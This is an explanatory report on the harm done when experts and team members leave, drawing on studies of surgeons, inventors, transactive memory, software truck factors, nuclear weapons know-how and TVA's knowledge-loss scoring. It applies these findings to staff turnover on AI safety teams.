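Heart surgeons provide a good test because many of them operate at several hospitals in the same year. A surgeon has the same training and talent at each one, so any difference in results must come from the hospitals or the patients. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano measured surgeons' performance by patient deaths. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations they performed there, but not with the number they performed at other hospitals.

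The version published in 2006, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, reports preliminary evidence that this comes from the surgeon's familiarity with a hospital's assets, which could include its equipment and the nurses and anaesthetists the surgeon usually works with. Referrals might explain some of the pattern, since doctors who hear that a surgeon does well at one hospital may send more patients there. Even so, the finding suggests that skill gained in one place is not fully available in the next.

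Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts, who research companies for investment banks and recommend whether to buy those companies' shares. Overall, analysts who switched employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest among those who moved to less capable firms and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved to equally capable firms did worse for about two years, and those who moved to better firms had no significant decline. Stars who brought teammates along seemed to keep even the skills specific to their old firm.

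Analysts choose when to move and whom to bring, so moving together may look advantageous partly because only good teams do it. Bankruptcy removes some of that choice, because the employer collapses whether or not the team was working well. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that US inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. These inventors still chose whether to stay together, so some of the selection problem remains, but the result is consistent with the analysts' experience and Jaravel's account of team-specific capital.

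Researchers depend on their tools as well as their colleagues. In *The returns to physical capital*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied accidents and other adverse events in research laboratories. Scientists who lost specialized equipment and materials they had created over time for a particular purpose produced less from then on, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered. Someone who resigns after years of building internal software they cannot take with them is in a similar position.

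A group exit is likely to be worse for the employer than the same number of separate exits over several years. The leavers keep much of their team-specific capital, and they include the people who could best have reconstructed the work for a successor.

### How far a safety research lead resembles these experts

A safety research lead has more in common with Jaravel's inventors than with the German professors. Members of a small team work together on most of their projects, and the share of joint work was one of the best predictors of how much an inventor lost. Waldinger's finding about local colleagues is more relevant to the rest of the company. An engineer on an unrelated product would probably do the same work as before, even if the lead had been the company's best-known scientist.

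The loss may be smaller for safety teams because their members have had less time to work together. Much of the work of safety teams is only a few years old, so most teams have had less time to build up team-specific capital than inventors with a decade of joint patents. But a year on a safety team may also build more of it, because a lead and their team may work together every day, while the typical pair of inventors had shared a single patent.

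When a lead resigns, the loss of ideas should be milder than after a death, because the lead is usually still working and former colleagues can read what the lead publishes. Those colleagues may also be able to ask general questions, but confidentiality will often rule out the most useful ones, such as why a particular test gave a strange result on an unreleased model. The team could therefore lose the working partnership nearly as completely as after a death, while the wider field keeps most of the lead's ideas.

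The comparison with academic stars is weakest on access to resources. More than half of the life scientists' coauthors held a major research grant of their own when the star died, so they did not need the star to pay for their work. Staff on a company's safety team have no such grants. They may rely on their lead to obtain computing time, new posts and early access to models, and to get a hearing before a release. Azoulay and colleagues caution that their comparison of coauthors at the star's own institution could not separate the effect of losing the star's ideas from that of losing the star's protection in the competition for resources such as laboratory space. Losing a patron could therefore hurt a safety team even though it apparently did not hurt the life scientists.

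Hiring an equally talented replacement would not solve the problem quickly. The evidence on surgeons and analysts suggests a new lead would at first perform worse than they did in their previous job, and the evidence on inventors suggests the existing members would need years to work as well with the newcomer as they did with the expert who left. Promoting someone from inside the team would partly avoid both difficulties, if anyone senior enough remains.

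The studies of deaths and dismissals measure papers, patents and pay. A safety lead's most important contribution may be recognizing when a reassuring test result is wrong, and a team that lost this ability could still publish as many reports as before.

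## Who in a team knows what

Over the years, close collaborators develop transactive memory, a shared sense of who knows what. Daniel Wegner and colleagues described it in couples in the mid-1980s. One partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of car repairs. Together they remember more than either could alone, as long as each knows what the other keeps track of.

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that transactive memory involves more than knowing who knows what, the common shorthand for it. Members also have to know different things, and they need habits for passing new information to the right specialist and getting it back. These parts reinforce each other. Each question to a specialist gives the group a more accurate picture of who knows what, and a specialist whom others rely on has reason to learn more. Over time, the members' knowledge overlaps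 less. This makes an established team efficient, but it also makes a departure more harmful, because the remaining members had no reason to learn what the leaver knew.

Transactive memory forms mainly through working together and talking often. People who have little experience of each other guess what the others know. In one experiment that Lewis and Herndon cite, people used gender stereotypes to infer what their partner knew, and the pair divided the work accordingly. Teams spread over several sites develop transactive memory less well when they have strong subgroups.

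### Training together and apart

In the best-known experiment on transactive memory in work groups, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995, *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*) taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. People who had trained in a group stayed with the same partners, while the others joined new groups.

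The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. After analysing videotapes of the sessions, Liang and colleagues attributed the advantage mainly to transactive memory. They assessed transactive memory by whether members specialized, trusted each other's knowledge, and coordinated smoothly.

The individually trained groups resemble a team made up entirely of qualified new hires, in which each member has learned the job but none knows what the others are good at. Building a radio is a short task with a known correct result, so the experiment is better evidence that this kind of knowledge matters than of how much it matters in research.

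### Replacing one member

Most teams lose one or two people at a time, which can be worse than replacing the whole team. In a 2007 experiment, Lewis, Belliveau, Herndon and Keller replaced one member of some groups before an assembly task. These groups did worse than both the groups that had stayed the same and the groups whose members had all changed.

The remaining members kept their old division of expertise although it no longer fitted. They tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected that person to fill the leaver's role. Lewis and Herndon report that the poor results came from errors in how members shared and retrieved knowledge, not from gaps in what the group knew. Groups coached to pause and reflect on what each member knew avoided the harm, and even did better than groups that had lost nobody. The coaching takes little effort, but the evidence for it comes from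 a single laboratory task.

How a group communicates also affects how well it absorbs a newcomer. In *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018), 109 groups of four built a small program with a graphical tool that almost no participant had used before. Members sat in separate rooms and communicated only by instant message. In some groups everyone could message everyone, while in the others three members could message only the fourth. After a practice session, the experimenters replaced a randomly chosen member in some groups. The newcomer had the same training materials as the person they replaced, including the specialist information, but had missed the practice.

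Replacing a member added about 0.7 errors to the program in groups where everyone could talk to everyone, and removed about 1.6 in hub groups. The difference between these effects is statistically significant, but the 0.7 increase is smaller than its standard error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that communication structure changes the effect of replacing a member than that replacement harms groups where everyone can talk to everyone.

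Argote and colleagues suggest that a hub group's structure is simple enough for a newcomer to understand at once, and that the others have to talk to the newcomer because there are so few channels. Members of hub groups did send their newcomers far more messages. An open group's way of working is fitted to particular people and hard for an outsider to see. But open groups had the stronger transactive memory as long as nobody left, so a team that reorganized around a hub to prepare for departures would have weaker transactive memory until someone left.

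Replacing the person at the hub did no more harm than replacing anyone else. But the experimenters had assigned that position at random, whereas in a real organization the person at the hub is usually there because of their experience or skill.

### Losing a well-connected colleague

A study of 38 restaurants in an international chain provides some evidence on people who became central in the course of their work. *Turnover, social capital losses, and performance* (Shaw, Duffy and colleagues, 2005) combines supervisors' ratings, turnover records and sales with staff surveys about who dealt with whom. It focuses especially on employees who connected people who otherwise had little contact.

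According to *Attention CEOs*, the University of Arkansas' account of the study, restaurants with very high turnover did worse than more stable ones, but losing a few central employees hurt performance most in the stable restaurants. A plausible reason is that a restaurant where staff come and go constantly never builds much of a network to lose. The researchers had also expected the damage to depend on how densely connected the staff were, but the data did not support this.

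The well-connected employees were not necessarily managers or the most skilled workers, so a company that guards only against losing senior staff could overlook the person who links two groups. Jon Johnson, one of the researchers, expected the effect to be stronger in product development and senior management than in restaurants, where turnover can reach 90 percent a year. That is a conjecture, and 38 restaurants are a small sample, but the work of safety teams is much more like product development than restaurant work.

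### The truck factor

Software engineers describe how much a project depends on a few people by its truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. The concern predates any formula for calculating this number. In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the mailing list for the programming language Python what would happen if the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, suddenly died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

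Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from a project's version history, the record of who changed which file and when. Their program works in five steps:

1. It lists the current source files, leaving out documentation and code that comes from other projects.
2. It merges accounts that belong to the same person.
3. It traces who created each file and who changed it later.
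4. It scores each person's authorship of each file, and names the main authors.
5. It removes the person who is an author of the most files, then the next, until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

The authorship score in the fourth step is

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not, DL is the number of changes they have made to it, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A person counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file, so a file can have several authors.

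Suppose Ana creates a file, changes it ten times and then leaves the project, and Ben takes over. Under this formula, Ben becomes a second author with his ninth change and overtakes Ana with his sixteenth. Ana remains an author until Ben has made 26 changes, no matter how many years that takes.

For example, in a project with ten files, Ana is the only author of four, Ben of two and Chen of two, and Ana and Ben share the other two. Removing Ana, who has the most files, leaves six files with an author. Removing Ben as well leaves two, which is fewer than half of the ten, so the truck factor is 2.

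Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these, 34 percent had a truck factor of 1 and another 31 percent had a truck factor of 2. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

They then asked the developers whether the results were right, and analysed replies from 62 projects. Excluding unclear answers, developers of 84 percent of the projects agreed or partly agreed that the program had found the main authors. Developers of only 53 percent agreed or partly agreed that losing these people would put the project in trouble. Developers of 27 projects disagreed, and in 21 of these the reason they gave was that somebody else could take over. So the method is fairly good at finding the people who wrote most of a project, but much less reliable at predicting what would happen if they left.

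### Projects that lost all their main developers

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found 315 (16 percent) that had at some point lost every developer in their truck factor, the smallest group whose departure would stall the project. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived, meaning that at least one new main developer took over. In 86 percent of the survivors, only one person took over, usually within a year.

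In just over half of the surviving projects, the new main developers had all contributed before the loss, and in 41 percent they were all newcomers. Having many contributors was no protection, since the surviving projects had a median of 32 developers and the failed ones had 47. The surviving projects were also younger, and Avelino and colleagues suggest that some of the older projects may simply have been finished.

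The study counts a developer as gone after a year without a change to the code. The researchers found that about 18 percent of main developers had at some point returned after a longer break, so some of the 315 losses may have been temporary.

Of the new main developers who explained why they had stepped in, 53 percent said they were using the software themselves. A company's safety work has no such outside users to take it over, because most of it is confidential. But a company can pay for a replacement, as a developer of one sponsored project pointed out in the 2016 survey. The 41 percent survival rate is therefore a poor forecast for a company team, though it shows that one capable successor is often enough when they have the full record of the work.

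### What authorship misses

Version history shows who wrote a file, but people also learn about a file by reviewing changes to it, discussing its faults and deciding what it should do. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a senior engineer who leads a team and hardly writes any code. That engineer may know more about the project than anyone else, but a program that counts only code changes would not list them as a key person. An earlier study it cites found that in about a third of projects, some of the real key people had contributed mainly in ways the version history did not capture.

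In a survey, 269 engineers ranked writing code highest as a way to create and share knowledge, followed by code review and written discussion of bugs and tasks, with meetings well below these. Most respondents thought a project would be in trouble before 20 percent of its files had been abandoned. Avelino's method sets the threshold at more than half, so its truck factors are too high by these engineers' standards.

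Including reviews and meetings improved the estimates only slightly. Jabrayilzade and colleagues built a program that included them and compared its results with engineers' own estimates for 13 projects at the software company JetBrains. The program's average error was 5.46 people, compared with 5.80 for Avelino's method. Review data were scarce and only 14 engineers answered, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that knowledge gained in conversation is hard to recover even from good records.

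*Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues, 2022) uses only discussion. It groups the words in about 300,000 reported issues and 1.3 million comments from 518 open-source projects into topics, and identifies the "keepers" who knew most about each one. When a keeper left abruptly, the team's familiarity with that topic tended to fall. This method is closer to transactive memory than counting files is, but it records only what people put in writing.

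Jabrayilzade and colleagues found in interviews that one project needed up to six person-months to recover after a key engineer left, and that some teams had to rewrite whole parts of their software. Former colleagues were often willing to answer questions, but their answers tended to be too general to help with the details.

### Code review as a way to spread knowledge

In code review, a colleague reads and comments on a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. The main purpose is to catch mistakes, but the reviewer also learns about code they did not write. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, cite a finding by Rigby and Bird that review increases the number of files a developer sees by 100 to 150 percent.

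Hajari and colleagues measured how code review affects a project's exposure to departures in five large projects, including the programming language Rust. They called a file "at risk" if at most one active developer knew it. On average, 80 percent of files were at risk when they counted only people who had written or changed a file, and 33 percent when they also counted reviewers. The 33 percent figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted anyone who commented on or approved a change as knowing the file, and a reviewer who approves a change quickly learns very little about it.

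The benefit also depends on who reviews the changes. In all five projects, a fifth of the reviewers did at least three quarters of the reviews. Hajari and colleagues reran the projects' history with different rules for choosing one reviewer per change. The percentages show how each rule changed the number of files at risk and how well the reviewers knew the files, compared with what really happened.

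| Who reviews | Files at risk | Reviewers' expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever has changed the files most | +26% | +11% |
| Whoever would learn most | +72% | −41% |
| Whoever would learn most and seems likely to stay | −30% | −24% |
| A likely stayer who would learn when few people know a file, otherwise an expert with time to spare | −28% | +3% |

Always asking the expert to review concentrates knowledge further. Asking the person with the most to learn backfires because many of those people soon leave the project. The last rule avoids most of this trade-off by using experts where knowledge is already safe and choosing reviewers who will learn where it is at risk. These results come from simulations, which assume that a substitute reviewer would have learned as much as the real one.

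### What to count in a safety team

Little of what a safety team knows is about particular code files, so its truck factor has to be calculated over other units. Three plausible units are an evaluation, a safety case and an outside contact, such as a researcher at an independent testing organization.

| Unit | Who appears in the records | Who else may know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Whoever wrote the test code | People who read the transcripts and judged whether a low score was real |
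| Safety case | Whoever drafted the text | Reviewers who attacked the argument, and whoever decided which doubts were acceptable |
| Outside contact | The person named in the agreement | Colleagues who joined the calls |

It helps to know who could take over each unit next week without help. For an evaluation, that person must be able to run it on a new model and recognize a faulty result. For a safety case, they must be able to explain why the argument holds and notice when a new model breaks one of its assumptions. For an outside contact, the successor needs the other person to know and trust them, which reading old emails will not achieve. If the person who left was the only named contact for an outside evaluator, the company may have to rebuild the relationship from the start.

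The units also need different weights. Avelino's method treats all files as equal, which can badly distort the result. It put the truck factor of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, at 250 when thousands of small installation recipes were included, and at 2 without them. A safety team could likewise look secure because many people can run its routine tests, even if only one person understands the evaluation used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

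Engineers in the JetBrains interviews said that teams of fewer than about six to eight people can keep track of who knows what without a tool. The lead of a team that size could list its evaluations, safety cases and contacts, with the names of the people who could take over each one. Where there is only one name, a second person can read the evaluation transcripts, review the safety case or join calls with the contact while the first is still there. This works better if the lead has people try the task, since someone who has only sat through a review may not be able to run the evaluation.

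## What written procedures protect and what they miss

Colleagues can review someone's work or join their calls only while that person is still there, but a newcomer can follow a written procedure without having met the person who left. How well a procedure makes up for a departure depends mostly on how often people repeat the work in the same form.

### Shops, laboratory groups and federal projects

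The clearest evidence for procedures comes from retail. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) analysed 48 months of turnover data from the US stores of a major chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The effect depended on process conformance, the extent to which managers try to run a store according to prescribed standards. Higher turnover did not hurt performance where managers enforced the standards, but the harm was pronounced where they tolerated deviations.

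All of these stores belonged to one chain, so they probably differed in whether staff followed the standards, not in whether standards existed. Once staff have drifted from the manual, only they know how the store actually works, and a newcomer who reads the manual learns a method that nobody uses. A safety team that kept changing its tests without updating the documentation would have the same problem.

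Managers choose how strict to be about procedures, and a strict manager may also be better at hiring and training, which would itself reduce the harm from turnover. Experiments can rule out this explanation. In a laboratory experiment that Rao and Argote published in 2006, some groups had assigned roles and set procedures while others had neither. Replacing members harmed the unstructured groups more.

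Structure may protect a group from turnover partly because a structured group learns less and so has less to lose. Kathleen Carley's 1992 paper *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* describes a computer simulation of organizations that face a stream of similar but not identical problems. Each problem is too complex for one person to understand in full, and members make decisions from their own past experience. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, especially when members could not split a problem into separate parts. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but these describe an AI evaluation team quite well. The result also matches the trade-off that Argote and colleagues found between hub groups and open ones.

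The retail results might not apply to project work, because projects differ from one another more than days in a shop do. *When does employee turnover matter?* (Hong, 2025) studied information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies from fiscal year 2015 to 2021. Turnover among IT staff was associated with project delays. The delays were smaller in agencies that had standardized their tasks and in those that gave central authority to a chief information officer, the executive in charge of an agency's IT. Both arrangements helped most when the leavers had resigned or were managers.

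Hong's explanation is that an agency's structure can preserve knowledge about its tasks. Staff in a central office that oversees every project still know how the agency runs them after a project manager resigns. This is encouraging for safety teams, which have often lost senior people who chose to leave. But an agency with strong central control may be better run in other ways, and delay is only one measure of a project, since a team can follow a standard process, finish on time and still deliver something that works badly.

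Procedures also seem to have limits in routine work. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2019) followed 30 divisions of a single public agency. For tasks with high process conformance, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell, but in Ton and Huckman's strict stores, more turnover had no negative effect. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that a good manual can help a team cope with ordinary turnover and may not be enough if a large share of the team leaves at once, because somebody has to teach newcomers to use the manual and notice when it is out of date.

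### What weapons designers could not write down

Ton and Huckman limit their advice to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. Designing nuclear weapons is a very different kind of work. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a well-known study of what documents miss, draws on designers' recollections and the history of how the weapons spread between countries.

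The designers had detailed records, including drawings, test data and computer programs that simulated an explosion. But the programs were approximations, and a designer needed judgement to know when to trust them. The designers said they formed this judgement by predicting how a device would behave, testing it and finding out where they had gone wrong, and by working for years beside someone who had done this many times. They did not think a newcomer could get it from the files.

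The history of the atomic bomb fits this account. Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943 and tested one in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the tested design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own bomb until August 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos, did not test one until October 1952. Both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium, so the delays don't reflect missing know-how alone.

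The spread of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, is a peaceful example without this complication. Physicists had published many papers about it, but Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. The two sociologists saw some hope in this, as the title of their newspaper article that year suggests: *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

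The designers' testimony should be treated with some caution because they had an interest in continued testing. In the 1980s, as pressure grew for a ban on nuclear tests, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California argued that nobody could be sure ageing weapons still worked without testing them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* points out that the laboratory's main product was nuclear tests. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and the only public dissenter at Livermore, told Congress that the weapons could stay reliable without tests.

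Even so, Kidder's argument depended on the judgement of experienced designers, as well as on remanufacturing the weapons. The two sides disagreed about whether experienced people needed to keep testing, but neither claimed that the files would be enough without them. The United States ended underground testing in 1992 and has kept its weapons in service since, which supports Kidder. But it relied at first on designers who had learned their trade during the testing years, so the early success is weak evidence that designers who have never seen a test could do the same.

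### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The facilities that made it in the 1980s closed in the 1990s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, needed it again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The official account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

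When the refurbishment programme began in 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among its highest risks. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in production had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. NNSA had a sensible three-part plan:

- build the new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process;
- practise in the pilot plant in the meantime;
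- develop a substitute material.

The factory opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the delay halved the time for relearning. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so the people building it were also out of practice. NNSA stopped paying for the pilot plant after 2003 because other weapons had priority, and restarted the work in 2004 on a smaller scale than first planned. It dropped the substitute early because it was confident it could make Fogbank again and because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

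In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort across the laboratories and factories failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to fix the production problems;
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all;
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had nothing to assemble.

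A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned NNSA that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

NNSA disputed part of this account in answers to common questions, published in August 2009 and reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency denied forgetting the recipe and said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting complex production from nothing, but it accepted that losing experienced staff had made the task harder. It also said that it had solved the problems and that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

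A senator who wanted new weapons and facilities cited Fogbank as evidence of decline. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed that programme, blamed poor planning at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. GAO's evidence supports the emphasis on planning, since the late opening of the factory matches the delay to the programme almost exactly. But NNSA had to set aside two years for relearning only because the experienced people had left, and poor management then used up that time.

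The cause of the bad batches is another reason to be cautious about documentation. Los Alamos explained it in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in its weapons journal. The old process had left an impurity in one of the ingredients that Fogbank needed to come out right, and the modern process removed it by cleaning the ingredient better. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or mentioned it in an exit interview. Keeping the factory running with the same ingredients and equipment had protected the knowledge.

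*Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, takes the article as proof that NNSA only had to give the problem some emphasis. NNSA did recover the knowledge, but it had a good deal of money, some of the country's best laboratories, and old material it could compare with the new to find out what was wrong.

### Skills that people seldom use

Both nuclear examples involve work that had stopped or become rare. This is dangerous partly because skills decay, as the forgetting equation predicts, and there are at least three other reasons.

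People who know how to do a task may leave before the team next needs it, without having taught anyone. The table gives the chance that all of them will have left by then if a quarter of the team leaves every year, departures are independent, and new people learn the task only by taking part in it.

| Time between uses | One person knew | Three people knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 7% | Less than 0.1% |
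| 1 year | 25% | 2% |
| 2 years | 44% | 8% |
| 5 years | 76% | 44% |

Departures are often not independent. If three people who know a task leave together to join the same company, having three of them is little better than having one.

Working conditions also change while nobody is doing the work. The new Fogbank factory had different equipment and a cleaner ingredient, changes that a team making the material every month would have faced one at a time. When a team returns to a task after years, it has to work out which of the changes it meets all at once caused the trouble.

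A team notices within days that it lacks a skill it uses daily, because the work goes wrong, but it doesn't notice that it lacks a rarely used skill until it needs it, which may be when time is shortest. Even though NNSA knew that it had lost its experts, it overestimated how quickly it could manage without them.

There is some evidence that keeping long-serving employees is not enough on its own. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* (2025) used payroll records from 45 American states to study how state health departments handled the 2021 COVID vaccination campaign, an extraordinary task for all of them. Recent turnover predicted a department's performance better than the number of long-serving employees it had kept. The study estimates that cutting turnover by one percentage point would have cost about $1.6 billion in extra pay and prevented deaths valued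 at $2.4 billion.

This is only an association, and vaccination rates also depended heavily on politics, which may be related to turnover in state government. If the result holds, a plausible reason is that few of the veterans had run a mass vaccination campaign, so little of their experience applied to this one. Departments needed staff who already worked well together. Long service is more likely to help when the veterans have done the rare task themselves, as the Fogbank workers had.

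### Scoring the risk of losing someone

The nuclear power industry has had to plan for departures because many of its specialists were due to retire at about the same time. In 2005, the average age was about 47 among employees of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned utility that runs nuclear plants. The TVA's internal auditor, the Office of the Inspector General, reported that a third of the workforce could retire within five years.

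TVA developed a method of identifying the employees whose departure would harm it most. It gives each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon they are likely to leave and one for how hard they would be to replace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published an assessment of this type in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). Andrey Kosilov, who worked on nuclear knowledge management at the IAEA, described TVA's version in a 2011 set of teaching slides with the same title.

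| Score | Expected retirement | Difficulty of replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | This fiscal year or next | Critical and unique knowledge, undocumented and specific to TVA or the site; a successor needs 3–5 years of training and experience; nobody is ready |
| 4 | Third fiscal year | Critical knowledge, with some documentation or some overlap with staff elsewhere; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth fiscal year | Important knowledge that documents or colleagues on site also hold; 1–2 years |
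| 2 | Fifth fiscal year | Work with up-to-date procedures, or work that is not critical; less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth fiscal year or later | Common skills that outside recruits already have |

TVA bases the first score on a survey, run since 1999, that asks employees about their plans. Answering is voluntary, and about 80 percent do. TVA says employees increasingly understand that it uses the answers for planning and not for decisions about individuals. The employee's manager gives the second score.

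TVA multiplies the two scores and ranks people by the result. At 20 to 25, managers must act immediately, with a dated plan for finding and training a replacement. At 16 to 19, they draw up a staffing plan. At 10 to 15, they start to consider how to fill the position, and below 10 they only note that it will need attention.

For example, an engineer with unique knowledge who expects to retire in the third fiscal year scores 4 × 5 = 20 and goes to the top of the list. A colleague with equally rare knowledge and no plans to retire scores 1 × 5 = 5 and falls into the lowest group.

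Even for a utility, multiplying the scores can flag a position too late. A position with the highest difficulty score reaches the top group, which starts at 20, only when its holder has at most three years left, but a successor needs three to five years to learn the job.

The problem is much worse where people resign instead of retiring. Some critics call for nuclear-style care at AI companies, and this scoring method would be easy to copy. But few AI researchers are close to retirement, and someone thinking of joining a rival is unlikely to say so in a survey. Almost everyone would therefore get a 1 for expected departure, and the person on a safety team who is hardest to replace would score 5 out of 25. It would be safer to assume that anybody may leave next month and give everyone a 5 for expected departure, so that the ranking depends only on how hard each person is to replace.

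The scale for difficulty of replacement carries over better. It gives its highest score to knowledge that is critical, undocumented and specific to one site. Unlike a truck factor, it also includes an estimate of how long a successor would take to learn the job.

### Ways of passing knowledge on

A high score leads to a conversation about what the person knows and what would happen without it. TVA's options include writing the knowledge down, training or coaching a successor, getting the expertise from elsewhere, and changing the work so that nobody needs the knowledge. *Knowledge retention*, from the trade magazine KMWorld, gives a longer list that includes mentoring, job shadowing, job rotation and videotaped interviews. It advises organizations to identify the critical knowledge at risk and check for backup experts before choosing a method.

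Interviews work well for facts that a person could state but has never had a reason to, such as a time limit that once spoiled a test. They work less well for judgement, and they would not have revealed the Fogbank impurity.

Mentoring and shadowing can pass on judgement, because the successor makes decisions on real cases while the expert corrects them. This takes time and leaves the expert less of it for their own work. A successor also learns only from the cases that come up, so someone who shadows an evaluation specialist for three months between two major releases may never see a full round of tests.

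Overlap means hiring the successor before the expert leaves, and it usually makes the other two methods possible. It is also the most expensive of the three, because the organization pays two people for one job. TVA can time an overlap because it knows roughly when people will retire. A company whose researchers resign with a few weeks' notice can get the same effect only by always having two people who can do each critical job.

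Changing the work sometimes takes less effort overall than preserving the knowledge needed to do it. If a test gives misleading scores whenever a model's answers are long, the expert can spend a day fixing the test instead of an hour documenting the fault, and the successor won't need to know about it.

Some other federal bodies have followed TVA. Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009) reported that NASA and the Agriculture Department had started their own programmes. It also quoted the management scholar Jay Liebowitz, who said surveys consistently found that 80 percent of organizations had no formal strategy for retaining knowledge.

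Evidence that these programmes work is limited. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), a longer guide to the method, says the method has "proved itself in nuclear power plants", but the agency promotes it. A journal article by Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (2009), has a similar limitation, since James Boyles had worked at TVA for 26 years and three coauthors were at the IAEA.

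TVA's inspector general is more independent. *Succession Planning*, its first review of the subject, found that TVA had adopted several measures to deal with its ageing workforce, including knowledge retention. A later review, *TVA's Succession Planning*, found improvements. Neither review tested whether these measures made TVA's plants safer or helped them recover faster from departures. A good test would compare similar teams with and without a programme, but it would be hard to run because serious accidents are too rare to compare usefully and plants differ in many other ways.

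The case for mentoring and overlap therefore relies mainly on indirect evidence, such as the radio-assembly experiment and the study of inventors who lost a partner. Both suggest that working beside the expert helps a successor more than reading the expert's notes, but neither shows how much a short overlap helps.

### Which safety work a procedure can carry

Mostly repetitive safety work, such as sorting monitoring alerts and running existing tests, resembles the work in the shops Ton and Huckman studied. For these tasks, a company can expect written procedures to prevent most of the harm from ordinary turnover, provided that staff follow them and keep them current.

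Some AI safety work needs fresh judgement, such as designing a new test or weighing doubts about a safety case. Written rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework list the questions staff must answer before a release, but somebody still has to decide what an ambiguous result means. As in weapons design, new staff will learn this mainly by making such decisions with an experienced colleague.

Safety staff get less correction from experience than the weapons designers did. A designer predicted the result of a test, and the explosion showed whether the prediction was right. When a safety team concludes that a model is safe enough to release, and nothing terrible happens, the team cannot tell whether its judgement was sound or it was lucky. Safety staff may therefore be less reliable than designers with the same number of years of practice.

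A third group of tasks, such as the full round of tests before a major release or the response to a severe incident, has written steps but comes up rarely, as Fogbank production did. For these tasks, practice is likely to help more than better documents. A team could have a newcomer repeat an old round of tests on an old model and compare the results with the original report. It could also plant a fault in a test and see whether the newcomer finds it.

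An evaluation's results may depend on details of its code that nobody noticed, such as how it words instructions to the model or how often it lets the model retry. A successor who rewrites the code more neatly can change these details by accident, and the next model's lower score will then seem to come from the model rather than the new code. Running the old and new versions on the same model before discarding the old one would catch many such errors, even if nobody knows which detail mattered.

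## When turnover does no harm or helps

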